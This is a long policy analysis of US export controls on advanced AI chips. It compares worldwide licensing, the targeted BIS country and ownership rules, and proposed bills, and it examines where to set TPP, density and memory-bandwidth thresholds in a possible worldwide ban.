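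The top threshold was high, but companies were already planning projects of that size. TrendForce cites Nscale, a British company that planned to supply roughly 200,000 GPUs. At that scale, the investment condition is hard to justify on security grounds, because spending money on a data centre in Texas does nothing to protect chips in Britain from theft. The condition would give the United States more leverage in negotiations and bring construction there. Anyone who wants to slow the race to build more powerful AI should dislike it, because each giant cluster abroad would help pay for more computing power in America.

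The draft was soon withdrawn. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) tracks what appears to be the same text through White House review, from its submission on 26 February to its withdrawal on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) cites an administration official who described it as a draft and any discussions about it as preliminary. The government's website gave no reason, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether officials rejected worldwide licensing in principle or only this version.

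### How a licence could become a ban

A worldwide licence requirement means the government reviews every export sale. BIS approves or denies each one under its review policy, which it can change without changing the licence requirement.

The AI Diffusion Rule shows how little would have to change to turn a licensing system into a ban. One paragraph of the regulations required a licence for every destination, and another told officials how to decide applications. The second paragraph, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contained the presumption of denial for China, the presumption of approval for 18 allies and partners, the national caps and the policy of refusing anything above them. Changing the cap from "790,000,000" to "0" would have meant refusing every licence application for Brazil. Changing the presumption for the 18 from "approval" to "denial" would have done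 much the same for Japan. BIS would not have needed a new definition of an AI chip or a new legal theory for controlling chips made abroad.

For Japan, though, changing the review policy alone would have stopped few sales, because most Japanese buyers could use the licence exception and never apply. BIS would also have had to withdraw that exception, the small-order allowance and the special status of validated companies. The March draft was closer to a ban because, as Bloomberg described it, nearly all sales would have gone through the licensing process. A later administration could then have stopped those sales by telling officials to refuse applications.

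In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its review of H200 sales to China but kept the licence requirement. It could use the same mechanism just as well to tighten review.

Supporters of a ban might therefore accept worldwide licensing as a first step. Unlike an immediate ban, it would also create a record of where the chips went. After a few years of licence applications, purchase orders and twice-yearly chip counts, the US government would already know the location of many of the clusters that governments would have to register under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

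Allies have reason to fear the same thing. A Japanese company that builds a data centre under a presumption of approval has to trust every future administration to keep approving its replacement chips. An agreement between governments would reduce this risk but not remove it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, either side could rescind such an agreement, and BIS could then revoke the status of the validated companies that depended on it.

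Most allies need no licence today. But when BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the part that applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, as Morrison Foerster points out. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology can therefore be subject to US export law even if it goes straight to Japan. To ban such sales, BIS would have to extend the licence requirement to every country and adopt a policy of denial, without restoring the exceptions it has just removed.

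## The case for controlling rivals and diversion routes, as US law now does

BIS formally dropped the worldwide licence requirement in November 2026, after eighteen months of enforcing a narrower system that targeted distrusted countries and Chinese-owned companies. The November rule added five more countries to that system.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, gives the thinking behind this approach. The government wants the world to use American technology for ordinary business, and it wants to stop rivals from using the same technology against the United States. ("Super intelligence" in the title just means AI. An executive order changed the official term.)

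### Which countries need a licence

The licence requirement applies to three of BIS's country groups, as Morrison Foerster explain:

- **D:1**, countries that raise national security concerns, such as China, Russia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan
- **D:4**, countries that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan
- **D:5**, countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela

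The groups overlap, and China is in all three. Going by the lists in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, exports to about 45 countries and territories need a licence on these grounds. Israel is in D:4 but appears to be exempt, because BIS has been exempting countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, two groups that get more favourable treatment.

The five additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and does not treat them as hostile. The new requirement does not apply to buyers with a US parent company. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

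Under the country rules, sellers need no licence for any other member of NATO, any member of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines or Taiwan. The rules now treat Poland and Germany alike, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated them differently.

Sellers need a licence only for countries that BIS has singled out, though, and alliance does not decide which those are. Thailand is a treaty ally, and American presidents have designated Brazil, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar "major non-NATO allies", yet sellers need a licence for all six. They need none for neutral Switzerland or for India, which has no defence treaty with the United States. A ban with no exemption for allies would therefore end licence-free sales to every country that BIS has not singled out, not just to allies.

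The United Arab Emirates shows how BIS can open a country to some buyers only. In July 2026 BIS moved the country out of D:4 and into A:5, which by itself would have ended the licence requirement. But BIS also wrote the requirement back in by name, and waived it only for approved recipients. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists them:

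- government agencies, including the armed forces;
- eight named AI companies with headquarters in the United States, and their Emirati subsidiaries;
- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval lapses after 270 days, in early April 2027, unless they become "US companies", a term that BIS did not define.

An Emirati company that is not on the list gained nothing from the country's promotion. This is very different from an exemption for an ally, because BIS approves individual buyers and can withdraw each approval.

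### Chinese companies outside China

A rule based only on destinations would let a company in Shenzhen order chips through a subsidiary in Frankfurt. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company was located.

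In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the paragraph that held the new worldwide licence. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide licence, so sellers could reasonably wonder whether the older control on Chinese subsidiaries had lapsed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, settled the question in writing a year later, confirming that the control still applied. The guidance did not require data centres operating in good faith to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

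The test depends on who ultimately owns the buyer. If a Shenzhen firm owns a Singapore holding company that owns a Dublin company, a seller needs a licence to ship to the Dublin company. A Singapore start-up with Chinese founders and some Chinese investors, but no Chinese parent, falls outside this control. It may be a genuine Singaporean business, so BIS cannot tell from ownership alone where the chips will end up.

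### What China itself can buy

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It appears to have set the limits to fit the AMD chip, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000, and still faces a presumption of denial.

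The change applies only to exports from the United States to China and Macau, so it doesn't loosen controls on Russia or Iran. A chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to Shanghai under the more lenient policy. If it ships directly from Taiwan, or from a warehouse in Singapore, the presumption of denial still applies.

Oddly, BIS will consider a Chinese laboratory's application for H200s on the merits if the chips are for its site in Beijing, but will presume to refuse the same chips for its subsidiary in Paris. BIS does not explain the difference. It may have wanted the conditions below, which it wrote for shipments to China, to cover everything it approved.

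Shipments to China and Macau are capped at half of what American customers have received, measured in total computing power. The count runs from the product's first American sale to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could send 300,000 to China. Because the limit applies to each product separately, a chip designed for China alone would have a limit of zero. The limit doesn't shrink as a product ages, so if American buyers all moved on to newer chips, China could still receive H200s up to half the historical total.

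The independent laboratory that checks each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States, no Chinese control and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It tests a sample from each batch to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. This should catch a seller who ships a faster chip under the name of a slower one, but it does not track what happens to the chip after it arrives.

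**Customers.** The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and must describe the physical security at the buyer's site. It must also obtain the buyer's procedures for screening remote users, and give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's consent to share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company's customer from training a model on rented H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do with their models.

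The customer conditions are the weakest of the three. The seller relies on the buyer for most of the information it certifies, and American officials would need Chinese cooperation to check who logs in to a data centre in Beijing. BIS writes that it will "routinely confirm" the facts by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but that doesn't establish that a good method exists. The volume limit and the laboratory test are stronger because everything they depend on happens before the chip leaves America.

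### Why its defenders prefer a targeted system

The argument for targeted controls starts from who would use the chips to do harm. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security again cites hostile uses such as weapons and cyber-espionage. A cloud company in Lyon that rents accelerators to French hospitals does none of these things. Making it apply for a licence would slow American sellers down and lose them goodwill, and banning the sale would lose them the customer.

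Free access also gives Washington something to take away. BIS warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the export control system. It may also blacklist the companies involved. Malaysia has a reason to police its data centres if doing so might get it off the list, and Vietnam's neighbours have a reason to police theirs if they want to stay off it. Under a permanent ban on everybody, most of this leverage would disappear, because no country would have a supply of chips left to lose. (S. 4214's comparable-laws test would restore some of it, but a government would have to earn access by regulating AI rather than by catching smugglers.)

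One objection to controlling only rivals and diversion routes is that smugglers can move faster than regulators. BIS adds a country to the list only after seeing a worrying amount of diversion there, and by then the chips have gone. A broker who finds Malaysia difficult can try the Philippines or India next, where sellers still need no licence. A worldwide ban would be easier to police in this respect. Any accelerator built after the ban and found in Manila would be plainly illegal, and investigators would not have to trace its owners through holding companies. Smugglers could still take chips out of the United States or foreign factories, but they could no longer hide them among thousands of lawful shipments.

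How much leakage matters depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China some distance behind, a leak of a few per cent is tolerable, and cutting off France to stop it is absurd. Someone who worries, as Scher and colleagues do, about superintelligence being built anywhere will object more to lawful sales than to leaks, since present law would let a French laboratory buy a million accelerators.

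Defenders also have to explain why the government is licensing H200 sales to China while it tightens the rules for Malaysia. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the administration issued the November rule just as President Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping in China, and that the rule would hurt Chinese companies training models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. The two policies can be consistent, because BIS can track licensed sales of older chips to China, while chips in a data centre abroad may be newer and their Chinese user may not appear in any paperwork. But this defence relies on the customer checks in the January rule, which are its weakest part.

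### The case for selling more

Some people think even the present controls go too far. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025, saying that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 in four years. Critics object to the lost revenue, but their larger concern is that the controls make China less dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and would have to rework them to use chips from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. If Chinese developers can't get Nvidia's chips, they argue, those developers will do that work, and Huawei will gain the income and experienced users it needs to improve. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

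I expect this to work better on a neutral country than on China. An Indonesian company choosing its first AI servers may well stay with the same supplier for years. The Chinese government can see the risk of becoming dependent, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Dependence also takes years to build, but the buyer gets the computing power as soon as the chips arrive. A laboratory with 100,000 H200s, running at half their dense 16-bit peak, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days.

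The US government already acts on this argument for countries other than China. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign customers. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and help with finance. The order's stated aim is to reduce the world's reliance on AI from America's adversaries.

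The November rule works slightly against this programme, because an Indonesian-owned company now has to wait for a licence that a Chinese supplier would not require, while an American cloud company building in Jakarta does not have to wait. This difference encourages Indonesia to rent computing power from American companies instead of owning it, which keeps the customer but may annoy a government that wants its own AI industry. A no-exemption ban would end the hardware side of the programme, and supporters of exports would say that it handed those markets to Huawei. It is unclear how quickly Huawei could supply them, because it would have to make enough chips for the rest of the world as well as for China.

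### The case for tighter rules on China

Critics on the other side think that BIS gives China too much, and three bills before Congress reflect their view.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent BIS from relaxing controls on the most capable chips the way it relaxed its policy on the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority, in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The January rule has since adopted much of the same idea by requiring sellers to certify that exports to China will not delay American orders.

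The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with diversion. It would require advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location before export, and sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone astray. One method uses the speed of light. A server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a coded message and times the answer. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away:

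**300 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km**

A chip that replies quickly enough to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested. The method also cannot show who is using the chip. But it would answer the strongest practical argument for a wider ban, that nobody knows where exported chips go, without cutting off any honest buyer.

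Any of the three bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### What a ban would change for three buyers

Suppose a French-owned cloud company in France, a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia and a Chinese laboratory in Beijing each want 1,000 accelerators for their own AI work. The first two buyers have no Chinese customers. The ban in the last column covers every country and allows no licences.

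| Buyer | H200s today | B200s today | Under a no-exemption ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cloud company | No licence | No licence | No sale |
| Malaysian data centre | Licence needed | Licence needed | No sale |
| Chinese laboratory | Licence needed, case-by-case review | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No sale |

The French company can now buy freely, so it would lose the most legally. Under the ban it could keep the accelerators it has, but it could not replace them with American ones as they wore out. If the ban also covered reexports, as section 4 of S. 4214 does, the company could not move its servers to a new site in Germany for AI work either.

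Under the ban, the Malaysian data centre could not buy the chips at all, where now it faces only a delay. An American-owned competitor next door, which can now buy without a licence if the seller files its reports, would lose that advantage.

The Chinese laboratory would lose its chance of getting H200s, because officials could no longer approve them. Its legal access to B200s would change little. The ban would affect the laboratory mainly through the other two buyers. With no new American chips going to France or Malaysia, there would be fewer abroad each year to smuggle into China or rent to Chinese customers.

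## Where to set the teraflop threshold for a single chip

A worldwide ban has to specify how powerful a chip must be before the ban covers it. US law already has such thresholds in 3A090, the control list's entry for advanced AI chips, and anyone drafting a ban would probably start there. BIS wrote those thresholds to decide which sales to distrusted countries need a licence, so if they catch a chip by mistake, the seller has to do some extra paperwork. Under a worldwide ban, the same mistake could prevent a shop in Osaka from stocking a graphics card.

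### The thresholds in 3A090

Paragraph .a of the entry covers the most powerful chips and paragraph .b a weaker group. Both use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its arithmetic, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The text of the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets these limits:

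| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is always outside the entry. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is outside it if its density is below 3.2, and one between 2,400 and 4,800 only if its density is below 1.6. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) changed some dates in the entry's notes but no thresholds. The November 2026 rule mainly changed which buyers need a licence, but it also made it harder for some chip factories and packagers to show that a chip they handle falls outside paragraph .a.

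The odd-looking thresholds in paragraph .a probably come from the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in 2020. It has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04, so it is just above both thresholds. If BIS did base them on the A100, the limit was set by the best chip of 2020 rather than by an estimate of the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

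The rules are looser for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Neither paragraph applies to them unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. In that case they fall under .a, but sellers may be able to use one of two licence exceptions, ACA or NAC (Notified Advanced Computing). NAC requires the seller to notify BIS before shipping. Data-centre chips in .b are eligible for the same exceptions, but those in .a are not.

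This allowance keeps some gaming cards out of paragraph .a. Nvidia's RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a TPP of 1,976 and a chip of about 263 square millimetres, so its density is 7.5, well above 5.92. If Nvidia marketed the same chip for data centres, it would belong in paragraph .a beside the H100.

### Why a speed limit needs a density limit

TPP gets round the problem of precision that defeats a plain teraflop threshold, but it leaves another gap, because AI developers buy chips by the thousand and can buy more of a smaller one. Suppose the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia cut the design of the H100 into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958 and would be legal to sell, and four of them would do the arithmetic of the original. Density closes this gap because it doesn't change when the chip is cut up:

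**H100: 15,832 ÷ 814 mm² = 19.4**

**A quarter of an H100: 3,958 ÷ 203.5 mm² = 19.4**

The quarter-size chip has a total processing performance above 1,600 and a performance density above 5.92, so it falls under 3A090.a. The maker could get each piece below 1,600 by dividing the original chip into ten. Each piece then needs its own packaging, memory and links to the others, and the links slow the whole machine down.

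Nvidia's B30A, designed for China, shows that the worry is realistic. *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a research note from the bank MUFG, lists it with one processor die, a TPP of 30,000 and 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The B300, on which it is based, has exactly double each figure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth. A government could easily subsidise that difference. The two chips have about the same density, so a density limit would cover both or neither.

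A maker might try to lower a chip's density by attaching cheap, empty silicon. The definition makes this harder because it counts only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips. The maker would have to pay for extra silicon of this kind, since adding older silicon would not change the density.

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that version with the current paragraphs, which introduced the density limits.

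### Five chips

Makers' published figures are enough to classify most chips. The calculation takes the highest dense score at any precision.

| Chip | Dense speed × bit length | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside the entry |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, eligible for NAC or ACA |
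| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | about 37 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU, seventh generation (Ironwood) | 4,614 × 8 | 36,912 | not needed | 3A090.a |

Google does not publish the area of its chip, but the TPU's score of 36,912 puts it over the main limit at any density. Three of the five results are clear, since the H100, B300 and TPU all score more than three times the main limit. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which is correct if the threshold is 1,600.

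Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP 40 per cent over the limit. Nvidia advertises it at 3,352 trillion operations a second, but that is a sparse 4-bit figure, and the dense figure is half that. Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D for Chinese gamers and advertises it at 2,375 trillion, which works out at a TPP of 4,750, one per cent under the limit. Because Nvidia also doesn't sell the card for data centres, the entry doesn't cover it.

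The B300's score depends heavily on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits it does about 5,000 trillion operations a second, for a score of 40,000. Nvidia's added 4-bit speed raised the legal score by half, but a laboratory that trains at 8 bits gets no benefit from that speed. The practical value of 4-bit speed also affects the forecasts behind export policy. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, forecasts an American advantage in computing power of between 1.2 and 6.7 times after unrestricted H200 sales, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

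### How the H20 stayed outside

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 limit. The other limit in paragraph .b is a density of 3.2, which a chip with this TPP would reach if its area were 740 square millimetres or less. The H20 uses the H100's full 814. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that only 78 of the design's 144 blocks of processing cores are active. The idle silicon still counts as area, so it brings the density down to 2.9. Nvidia thus stayed under the density limit by padding the chip with modern silicon, which meant using a full-size die for a fraction of the arithmetic.

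Nvidia did not cut back the H20's memory. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, against the H100's 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory capacity or bandwidth. By Tom's Hardware's figures, the H20 is 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work and at least 34 times slower in the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. But SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, a newsletter article from when the chips were new, put one of Nvidia's designs for China, evidently the H20, more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at running language models.

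Both can be true, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and has to read all its parameters from memory for each. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, which fills 70 gigabytes. For a single user, memory sets the pace:

**H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens a second**

**H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens a second**

At 57 tokens a second the H20 uses less than 3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, so the H100's extra arithmetic speed would go unused. When many users share the chip, one reading of the parameters can serve all of them, and arithmetic speed matters more. On the same simple assumptions, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. Real systems also have to read a separate cache for each conversation, so the H100 overtakes at a higher number of users.

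The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training, because matching the peak arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s. But the distinction between training a model and running it is less clear than it was in 2023. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good answers, and the H20 does well at generating those attempts.

Washington eventually stopped H20 sales to China in 2025, though the chip was still outside 3A090, and by December of that year MUFG listed it as approved again. BIS could decide case by case because it was dealing with one product and one country. A worldwide statutory ban could not rely on that approach, so it would need its own memory test, like the one BIS added in January 2026 for sales to China. For the five chips above, a limit anywhere between 2 and 4 terabytes a second would work, since it would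 cover the H20 but not the RTX 5090, a gaming card with a memory bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes a second.

### A low fixed limit

A ban on every chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, with no density test or exemption for consumer products, would be simple to apply and would catch the H20. A maker who designed a chip just below the limit would have to sell ten of them to replace one H100.

It would also catch the $549 gaming card and almost every more expensive one, along with the workstations that architects and film studios use to render images. A single RTX 5090 has 42 per cent of an H100's TPP, so these cards are relevant to AI. But they have much less memory and lack Nvidia's fast links between chips, which makes a large cluster of them awkward to train on. Banning their export would inconvenience millions of people in order to block an option that a serious laboratory would use only if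 it had nothing better.

The United States has set a very low limit before. In October 2022 it added a category, 3A991.p, for chips that perform 8 trillion operations a second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The limit applies regardless of the operations' precision. The following year, Apple advertised 35 trillion for the AI unit of a phone chip. Although the category triggers licence requirements for only a few destinations, the Bureau of Industry and Security still made it eligible in 2023 for an exception that covers consumer communication devices. A ban without exceptions could not exempt such devices this way.

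Drafters can avoid most of this by copying the present allowance for chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, but the legal test would then depend partly on how the maker sells the chip. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000, which has a TPP of about 8,000, in workstation and server editions built on the same chip. A buyer could physically fill a server room with the workstation edition. This matters little under present law, because both editions are over 4,800 and only the licence exceptions differ. If a ban exempted workstations altogether, using the workstation edition in servers would be the obvious way around it.

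### A high fixed limit

The alternative is to set the limit near the top of the range. At the end of 2025, a ban on chips with a TPP of 60,000 or more would have covered only the B300 and chips that matched its performance. Such a ban would not affect gamers or universities, and it would have little effect on most foreign companies.

A high limit would also do very little. Four H100s have a higher combined TPP than one B300, and two B30As match it exactly. If using smaller chips adds only 20 per cent to costs, a high limit without a density test amounts to a modest tax on foreign AI laboratories. A density test could catch the B30A, but a density limit low enough to catch the H100 as well would bring the rule close to the present one.

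A fixed threshold would cover more new chips as they get faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) traces Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues, the best chip will be 2.6 times as fast after two years and 11 times as fast after five. A limit that covers only the flagship today would before long cover the cheapest new data-centre chip, and later gaming cards, though it is hard to say how much later. Starting from the RTX 5090, gaming cards would reach a TPP of 60,000 in about four and a half years at that pace. They could take longer, because the RTX 5090's TPP is only 27 per cent above that of the RTX 4090, which came out more than two years earlier.

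Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, according to the same paper, so a limit on memory bandwidth would go out of date less than half as fast as a limit on arithmetic speed. This is a second reason, besides the H20, to include a bandwidth limit.

Regulators have had to move fixed limits before. In 2006 they adopted a new formula for computer performance and set new control levels, according to the Federal Register. Ten years later they raised the limit for high-performance computers again, after an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinates export lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* notes that the President first had to send Congress a report on the new level. If a ban's threshold were written into the statute, changing it would be harder, because Congress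 would have to pass an act.

A fixed limit can also become too loose. If better algorithms bring the threefold yearly saving that Scher and colleagues cite, chips that are harmless enough to export today may not be in three years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this its main objection to chip controls and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example. DeepSeek released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. This is a good argument against a permanent threshold but a weaker one against limiting chips at all, because better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Chatham House also accepts that the controls do seem to restrict the computing power of Chinese companies.

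A fixed threshold will cover more ordinary products over time while permitting more capable AI. Lowering it by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms would not work, because a limit of 4,800 would fall to 1,600 after one year and 533 after two, and it would cover phones before the end of the third. Only a limit on cluster size could be lowered that far to keep up with algorithms.

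### A rolling limit

John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary that American companies be allowed to sell China chips at most marginally better than the best one China could make "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would reset the limit for each generation of chips, using an annual assessment by the intelligence agencies, and would measure chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The H20's memory bandwidth would have put it over the limit unless China already had a chip nearly as good.

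Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total computing power, including both domestic and imported chips, at 10 per cent of America's. He warned that without a cap the policy could suffer "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". Under his proposal, BIS could refuse a licence for an otherwise permitted chip if the total was getting too high. He would have applied the same threshold to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

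The proposal does not set a precise threshold, because Moolenaar did not say how much better a chip could be and still count as only marginally better. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* reports figures from the Institute for Progress that give Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's leading AI chip at the time, a TPP of 12,032 and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second. The TPP of Nvidia's H200 is 32 per cent higher and its bandwidth is 50 per cent higher, which seems too much to call marginal. The limits for case-by-case review that BIS adopted five months after the proposal are looser still, at about 75 per cent above the 910C in TPP and twice its bandwidth.

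The letter cites a Commerce projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips. If 200,000 is too few to be commercially relevant, the 910C doesn't count and the limit drops to some weaker chip. The 910C's specifications may also overstate its real performance. Moolenaar himself points to a report that DeepSeek had failed to train its latest model on Huawei's chips because of persistent technical problems. A limit based on those specifications would let China buy chips much better than any it could get to work.

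Moolenaar's main reason for this method, keeping Chinese customers dependent on American hardware, does not apply to a worldwide ban, which is meant to stop sales to countries such as Japan and France. A narrower reason still applies. If the United States refuses a French company a chip that the company could replace with an equally good one from Huawei, it loses a sale and slows nobody down. By that reasoning, the limit should be near the performance of the best chip that foreigners can obtain in quantity without American help.

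Someone who wants to stop superintelligence everywhere should still dislike a limit that rises whenever Chinese factories improve, because the ban would loosen as the danger grew. For that goal, the better response to Huawei's progress is to restrict chipmaking machines, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does, and leave the chip limit where it is.

### Defining the chips by their use

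Section 4 of S. 4214 avoids the need for a threshold by banning hardware for AI data centres and for training or deploying models "at scale", however fast the hardware is. This definition never goes out of date. It covers the H20, and it covers a gaming card in a server rack but not the same card in a home computer. However, it is harder to enforce than a threshold.

Under the end-use test in the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also applies when a data centre changes its use after the sale, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in that sale. This addresses the most obvious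 way to evade the rule, which is to buy chips for one purpose and then use them for another.

The rule excludes "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not think they pose the same threat. The exclusion is reasonable, but the accelerators that run these systems can also train language models. A definition based purely on use would accumulate more exclusions, perhaps for weather forecasting or drug research, and somebody would have to check each exempt use for as long as the chips lasted.

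Even here, BIS did not rely on use alone. The control applies to chips already in 3A090 and to computers and related products that contain them. A foreign data centre that rented out only H20s would therefore appear to be outside it, even if it had the 5,068 or more needed to exceed the rule's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP. Thresholds keep the number of sales to investigate manageable, which would matter even more under a worldwide ban because there would be far more sales to watch.

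The most workable ban would probably combine specification limits with an end-use test. It would ban chips marketed for data centres by their specifications, using roughly the present TPP and density limits plus a memory limit, and BIS could revise the numbers without an act of Congress. It would ban gaming and workstation chips only for use in large clusters. The end-use test would still be weak, but it would apply only to chips that make poor clusters anyway.

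### Evidence that would settle the number

Much of the disagreement is about facts that somebody could measure. The most useful would be the cost of getting around each limit. There is an estimate for the B30A, but judging a low limit requires comparing the cost of training a given model on RTX 5090 gaming cards, or on H20s, with the cost on H100s. A laboratory with a few hundred of each could measure this in weeks. A ban can exempt the gaming cards if training on them costs five times as much as on H100s, but exempting them would seriously weaken the ban if it costs only 1.5 times as much.

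A TPP limit achieves less when developers use more of their computing to run models rather than train them, because memory bandwidth then matters more. Running here includes the practice attempts a model makes during training. It would help to know how developers divide their computing, but they seldom publish the figures.

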